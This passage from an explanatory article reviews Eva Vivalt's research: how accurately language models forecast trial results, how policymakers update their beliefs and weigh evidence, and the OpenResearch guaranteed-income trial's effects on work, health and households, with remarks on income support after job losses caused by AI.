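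The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomized trials. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt compared it with two simple methods, one of them a meta-analysis of her older AidGrade data:

| Method | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other new papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
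| Meta-analysis, older AidGrade studies | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The first two columns of errors are in standard deviations. The comparison with the other new papers is fairer because it covers the same questions, and in that comparison Astra cut the mean squared error by about 39%. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials. After Vivalt adjusted for this where she could, the errors were 0.015 for Astra and 0.032 for the simple average. Astra's forecasts were also less exaggerated than the human ones seem to be. When its prediction was 0.1 higher, the result was about 0.086 higher.

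The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were useful. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Among the platform's human forecasters, by contrast, greater confidence went with larger errors.

These results have limitations. Most of Vivalt's 14,103 initial questions dropped out because the finished papers had no clearly matching result. Studies with detailed plans may also be easier to predict, and the models tended to do better with longer descriptions. She can't completely rule out that a model had seen some results, although none reported recalling any, and the models still beat the simple average after she removed the papers they predicted best. She mainly compared the models with simple rules, not with people answering the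 same questions, so the comparisons don't establish whether AI beats the platform's crowd.

A mean error of 0.098 is also large next to the average effect of 0.12 in her older data. An error of that size could easily change the decision on a program that is barely worth its cost. Vivalt thinks forecasts are most useful where no trial exists, and suggests running trials where the models' forecasts are uncertain and the result could change a policy. She also asks what economists gain from studies that "only modestly" change what people already expected.

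### How officials change their minds

Better evidence helps only if decision-makers interpret it well. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly through workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers (such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff), 40% were policy practitioners (mainly staff of the two banks and aid agencies), and 39% were researchers.

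In the main experiment, respondents considered programs that might raise school enrollment from 90%. They moved sliders to show how likely they thought each range of effects was. They then saw invented results from two studies, one of them two percentage points above or below their own average expectation. Some saw wide confidence intervals, some narrow ones and some none. Finally, they moved the sliders again.

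Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

new belief = old belief + k × (study result − old belief)

k is the weight on the new result, and it should be smaller when that result is less precise. Suppose someone expects a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 2, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 3.4. A person who ignores precision would change their estimate by the same amount in both cases.

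People gave more weight to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals, a bias the paper calls variance neglect. In a simulation with six new studies, a typical respondent would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The respondent's 95% range would be 31% narrower than the Bayesian's. The biases would persist even after nearly 50 studies.

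The evidence for each bias is weaker than these figures suggest. Only 55% of respondents' values of k fell between 0 and 1, where they should normally be. Within that range, the good-news effect was small and not statistically significant, though it was significant in a somewhat wider range. The test for variance neglect was significant in only one of three versions. Some respondents may have misunderstood the task or struggled with the sliders.

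Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programs. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they updated their beliefs, and online workers recruited for comparison showed similar biases. Training officials to update like researchers would therefore do little to close the gap. Changing how results are presented may help more, because people responded more appropriately to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

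Variance neglect matters most for small pilots, whose estimated effects are often large but imprecise. An official who overlooks the imprecision will expect too much when the government expands the program.

### Which evidence officials prefer

In 2020, for *How Do Policy-Makers Weigh Evidence?*, Coville and Vivalt invited the platform's users to predict whether officials would rather use a randomized trial from another region or a weaker kind of study from their own country.

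A related experiment with Sampada KC, published in 2025, asked policy professionals to choose between programs. According to World Bank slides, the sample was 156 government officials and practitioners at five workshops. The options varied in features such as whether the supporting study was experimental and where it took place. From many such choices, researchers can infer how much of one feature people will give up to get another. For example, if people regularly accept an effect two points smaller in return for local evidence, local evidence is worth about two points to them.

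*What policymakers want* (2026), by the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, cites Vivalt and Coville among work suggesting that local relevance or the expertise of whoever runs a program can matter to officials as much as rigor and impact. The People Lab notes that earlier studies mostly examined these features one at a time, and its own experiment varies several at once.

A preference for local evidence may be partly mistaken. Studies from the same country did not reliably predict each other in the AidGrade data, so an official who chooses a weak domestic study over a strong foreign trial may be worse off. Advice from a local expert is different because the expert may know whether the agency can deliver the program.

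## The OpenResearch trial of $1,000 a month

When Vivalt joined the OpenResearch study, American officials had little good evidence from their own country on regular cash payments. The US government had run four experiments between 1968 and 1980, but they suffered from faulty randomization, uneven dropout and misreported income, according to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Much of the newer evidence came from poorer countries.

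### Origins, money and people

The project began at Y Combinator Research, the nonprofit arm of a company that invests in start-ups. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, led the company at the time. He has often argued that people may need some kind of basic income if AI takes over their work, and Baggott (2024) reports in the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* that this belief drove the project. In July 2025 he told a podcaster that he was still "kind of excited" about universal basic income, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.

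Baggott reports that OpenAI, through OpenResearch, paid $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers. The total is plausible, since three years of payments to both groups come to $39.6 million. Baggott doesn't say who paid the rest, but credits the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation with helping to fund the research. In the employment paper, the team thanks the National Science Foundation and unnamed "private donors". In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What effects does guaranteed income have on U.S. citizens* (2024), Vivalt put the whole cost, including research, at over $60 million.

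Elizabeth Rhodes and Patrick Krause work at OpenResearch. The other investigators are Vivalt, the economists Sarah Miller (Michigan) and Alexander Bartik (Illinois), and the political scientist David Broockman (Berkeley). They wrote separate analysis plans under the shared title *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, and the order of names suggests how they divided the work. Vivalt is listed first on the plan for employment, Miller on the one for children, Bartik on the one for housing and moves, and Rhodes on the one for material hardship. Krause was thanked in the July 2024 employment paper for "extensive support in running the research project" but was not listed as an author until later versions.

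### How the trial worked

Two nonprofits ran identical programs, one in ten Texas counties around Dallas and the other in nine Illinois counties around Chicago. Participants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The nonprofits excluded people in subsidized housing or on federal disability benefits, who might have lost that help. Illinois passed a law so that participants could keep food assistance and several other benefits.

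Most participants (87%) responded to a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. Others came through social media or an app for food-assistance recipients. The researchers randomly selected 3,000 people from the eligible applicants, with targets for income and ethnicity, and everyone enrolled began receiving $50 a month. Months later, the researchers randomly assigned one in three to receive $1,000 a month instead. Participants hadn't known they could receive that much, so those in the comparison group had less reason to feel disappointed and stop answering surveys.

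The larger payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023. They were worth about 40% of the average household's income, which had been $29,900 in 2019. At the start, 58% of participants had jobs and 57% had children at home.

Interviewers from the University of Michigan surveyed participants after about 18 months and again after about 30, before the approaching end of the payments could change behavior much. They reached 97% of participants the first time and 96% the second. Participants also answered monthly online surveys and used a phone app to record everything they did on randomly chosen days. The team obtained employer-reported earnings from state records for people who consented and whom it could match. Participants received the payments whether or not they took part in the research.

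### Effects on work

In the latest version of the paper, from January 2026, Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked one to two hours less a week. Excluding the transfers, their income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, but recipients' incomes rose more slowly.

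The payments to the two groups differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. The losses per extra dollar were therefore:

recipient: $1,800 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 16 cents

household: $3,200 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 28 cents

A typical household still came out about $8,200 a year ahead.

The household figure is rough. When asked for a single total, participants gave answers that implied a loss of $4,300. The team scaled this down because similar single-total answers had overstated the loss in individual income. A later companion paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), supports a figure of about this size. It found that other household members' income fell by about $1,700 a year, which would make the total loss about $3,500.

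Vivalt told Clearer Thinking that the size of the household effects surprised her. Partners worked about 1.2 fewer hours a week on average, nearly as large a drop as recipients' own. A third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so if that average includes participants without partners, the drop per partner was probably three or four hours. However, the team had not planned this test in advance, and the result isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

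Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. They were more likely to apply for a job, but those who applied sent fewer applications. The average spell without work rose from 7.8 months to 8.6.

The researchers found no improvement in job quality across 35 measures, including pay, training, predictable hours and treatment by managers. One hope for guaranteed income is that the extra money will let people hold out for better jobs. The researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the increase in the number who did so was close to zero. Enrollment in further education did not clearly rise, though it may have among people in their twenties.

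### Why the figures changed

In the first version of the paper, income fell by $1,500 and employment by 2.0 percentage points, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). Another version put the income loss at about $2,000. In the September 2025 revision, income fell by $1,800 and employment by 3.9 percentage points, and household income fell by 29 cents for each dollar transferred.

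The choice of data matters a great deal, as the January 2026 estimates show:

| Data | Change in employment | Change in annual wages |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | −2.3 points | −$1,300 |
| Employers' reports to the state | −6.6 points | −$1,700 |
| Both combined | −4.1 points | −$1,600 |

The first version's figure of 2.0 points is close to the survey estimate. Vivalt wrote on Bluesky that the team had since obtained updated administrative data, and the later headline figures use the combined measure. This probably explains most of the change.

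Neither source is clearly right. Employers' reports omit most contract and gig work, so they would exaggerate the effect if recipients had moved into such jobs, but the surveys show no sign that they did. The reports also cover only 1,907 people. The combined estimate is a reasonable compromise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 7 points. The income loss is less certain. Its largest part, the $1,600 fall in wages, has a standard error of about $900, so wages might not have fallen at all.

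### Health, spending, children and politics

In the companion paper on health, the team found that stress and food security improved in the first year but that the gains soon faded. Recipients used hospitals more and spent about $20 more a month on medical care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed better physical health.

Recipients' recorded spending rose by at least $300 a month, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. They gained some assets but also took on more debt, so their net worth hardly changed.

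*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. But parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were paying closer attention. The number of births and most school outcomes did not change.

The paper on politics found no effect on participation and little on political preferences. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even though they worked less.

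Like stress, life satisfaction improved in the first year, but the improvement later disappeared. Vivalt suggested on Bluesky that people may have grown used to the money, or that their lives had improved less than they expected.

### Other cash programs

Most American guaranteed-income pilots seem to have had better employment results than this one. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people working by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

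Many of these pilots were small enough to easily miss an effect of 4 percentage points. With 100 people in each group and 60% of them working, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 7 points. Random errors tend to cancel out across 30 trials, so small samples alone can't explain why the average is positive. Uneven dropout could explain it if recipients who had found work were more likely to keep answering surveys. Many programs also paid less, or for a shorter time, which would give people less reason to cut back on work.

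The Economic Security Project, which advocates guaranteed income, drew a stronger conclusion from more than 40 pilots, arguing in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. But its review combined randomized trials with weaker study designs and participants' own accounts. Employment often rises over time, especially after a recession, so before-and-after comparisons can overstate the effect of cash by including jobs that people would have found without it. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than a typical pilot because it was large, had a comparison group and lost very few participants.

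Results from poorer countries are much more positive. A meta-analysis of 115 studies covering 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries found that transfers improved ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, school enrollment, psychological well-being and the amount people worked (abstract quoted in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*).

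Vivalt told Clearer Thinking that the difference might arise because outcomes that start very low are easier to improve, and because a little money may go further where people can't otherwise pay for a productive investment. A farmer who buys a tool with the transfer may have more reason to work, whereas an American with a low-wage job may be able to afford to work fewer shifts. This is a clear case of the external validity problem, since an official in Illinois could not have predicted even from 72 programs in poorer countries whether employment would rise or fall.

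### Objections to the trial

Some critics blame the pandemic for the weak results. Both groups lived through it, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it could have changed how people responded to the money. Vivalt replied on Bluesky that most of the fall in employment came later and that effects during the pandemic were, if anything, "more muted". The main estimates also give 70% of the weight to the 2023 survey and 30% to the 2022 survey. This evidence is a good answer to the claim that the results would have been better in normal times. It doesn't show what would happen in a weak labor market, because low-wage workers' pay was rising quickly in those years and people could expect to find another job.

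The three-year limit is a more serious problem. Someone who knows the money will stop has good reason to keep a job or use the time to prepare for a better one. Recipients did search for work more in the final year, and the employment gap began to close. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work more. But under a standard economic model, people who expected the money to end would have saved about 90% of it, and recipients saved almost none. They seem to have treated it largely as ordinary income, so they may have responded more like people with a permanent payment than the time limit suggests.

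Another objection is that this is just one study. Vivalt has called that framing "misleading", but she was discussing effects on children. Baby's First Years, a separate American trial of cash for new mothers, had also found mixed results for children. The evidence on employment is less consistent. Baby's First Years found no effect on mothers' employment, while a program in Compton, California, that paid about $450 a month for two years found moderate falls in income. Vivalt also told Clearer Thinking that people should not trust any one study too much.

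She is an investigator on two other large trials that should help. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the Chicago Resilient Communities Pilot was to give 5,000 people $500 a month for one year, with about 7,000 others for comparison. The second trial covers surrounding Cook County, which used a lottery to choose 3,250 recipients from 12,488 applicants who had documented their eligibility. The recipients got $500 a month for two years, ending in January 2025. *Cook County Promise Pilot* (Leader-Smith, Schexnider and colleagues, 2025) describes the lottery and payments but does not yet estimate the program's effects.

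These trials also address a weakness in the first one. If one recipient buys a car and another goes back to school, the average may not show either change. In Chicago and Cook County, the researchers asked people in advance what mattered most to them, so they can test whether the cash helped each person with those priorities.

The last objection is about values, since some people see more leisure as a failure. Vivalt told Baggott that there was "no judgment" in the finding. Many benefits discourage work by shrinking as people earn more. These payments did not shrink, so recipients who worked less were choosing time over money. Baggott gives the example of Maggie, a single mother of eight with two jobs, who could now watch almost an entire movie every week.

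This argument is persuasive about the recipients' own welfare. Taxpayers may still care whether a program increases work or education, and this one increased neither. But the reduced work costs them little, because most of the 28 cents is income the household itself gives up. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government loses only about 4 cents in tax per dollar transferred.

### Income support after job losses from AI

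The trial is only partly relevant to the future that interested Altman. It mainly found that people work somewhat less when they have extra money and jobs are available. If AI eliminated a large share of jobs, officials would worry less about people choosing to work less, since anyone who stopped working might free up a job for someone else. They would need to know how people manage after losing a wage they can't replace, which the trial did not test.

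People in the comparison group had an average income of about $36,600 a year, so payments of $12,000 a year would replace only about a third of it. Payments to everyone could also change prices, wages and taxes in ways that a trial with 1,000 recipients can't detect.

Recipients spent the money mostly on ordinary needs, and Vivalt estimated that only about 1% went to alcohol, tobacco and gambling. That is some reassurance for anyone who fears that people would waste unconditional support. But recipients saved almost nothing and did not move into better jobs, so a government that wanted displaced workers to retrain would probably have to do more than send them cash.

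Vivalt discussed the trial with Clearer Thinking in December 2024. Asked whether it was bad that people worked less, she said that in a world where AI "does really take off" and many people can't find work, this might be fine if there were other things they wanted to do. Asked what the trial meant for basic income in such a world, she said "it's not going to solve all the problems that people thought". She did not oppose the policy, but thought governments should adopt it for the right reasons, such as giving people more flexibility and temporarily improving their finances.

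Her first remark was hypothetical, and the trial offers limited support for it. Recipients valued extra free time enough to give up pay for it, but they chose how much to work, and most kept their jobs. People who lose their jobs to AI would not have that choice and might value the same free hours much less.
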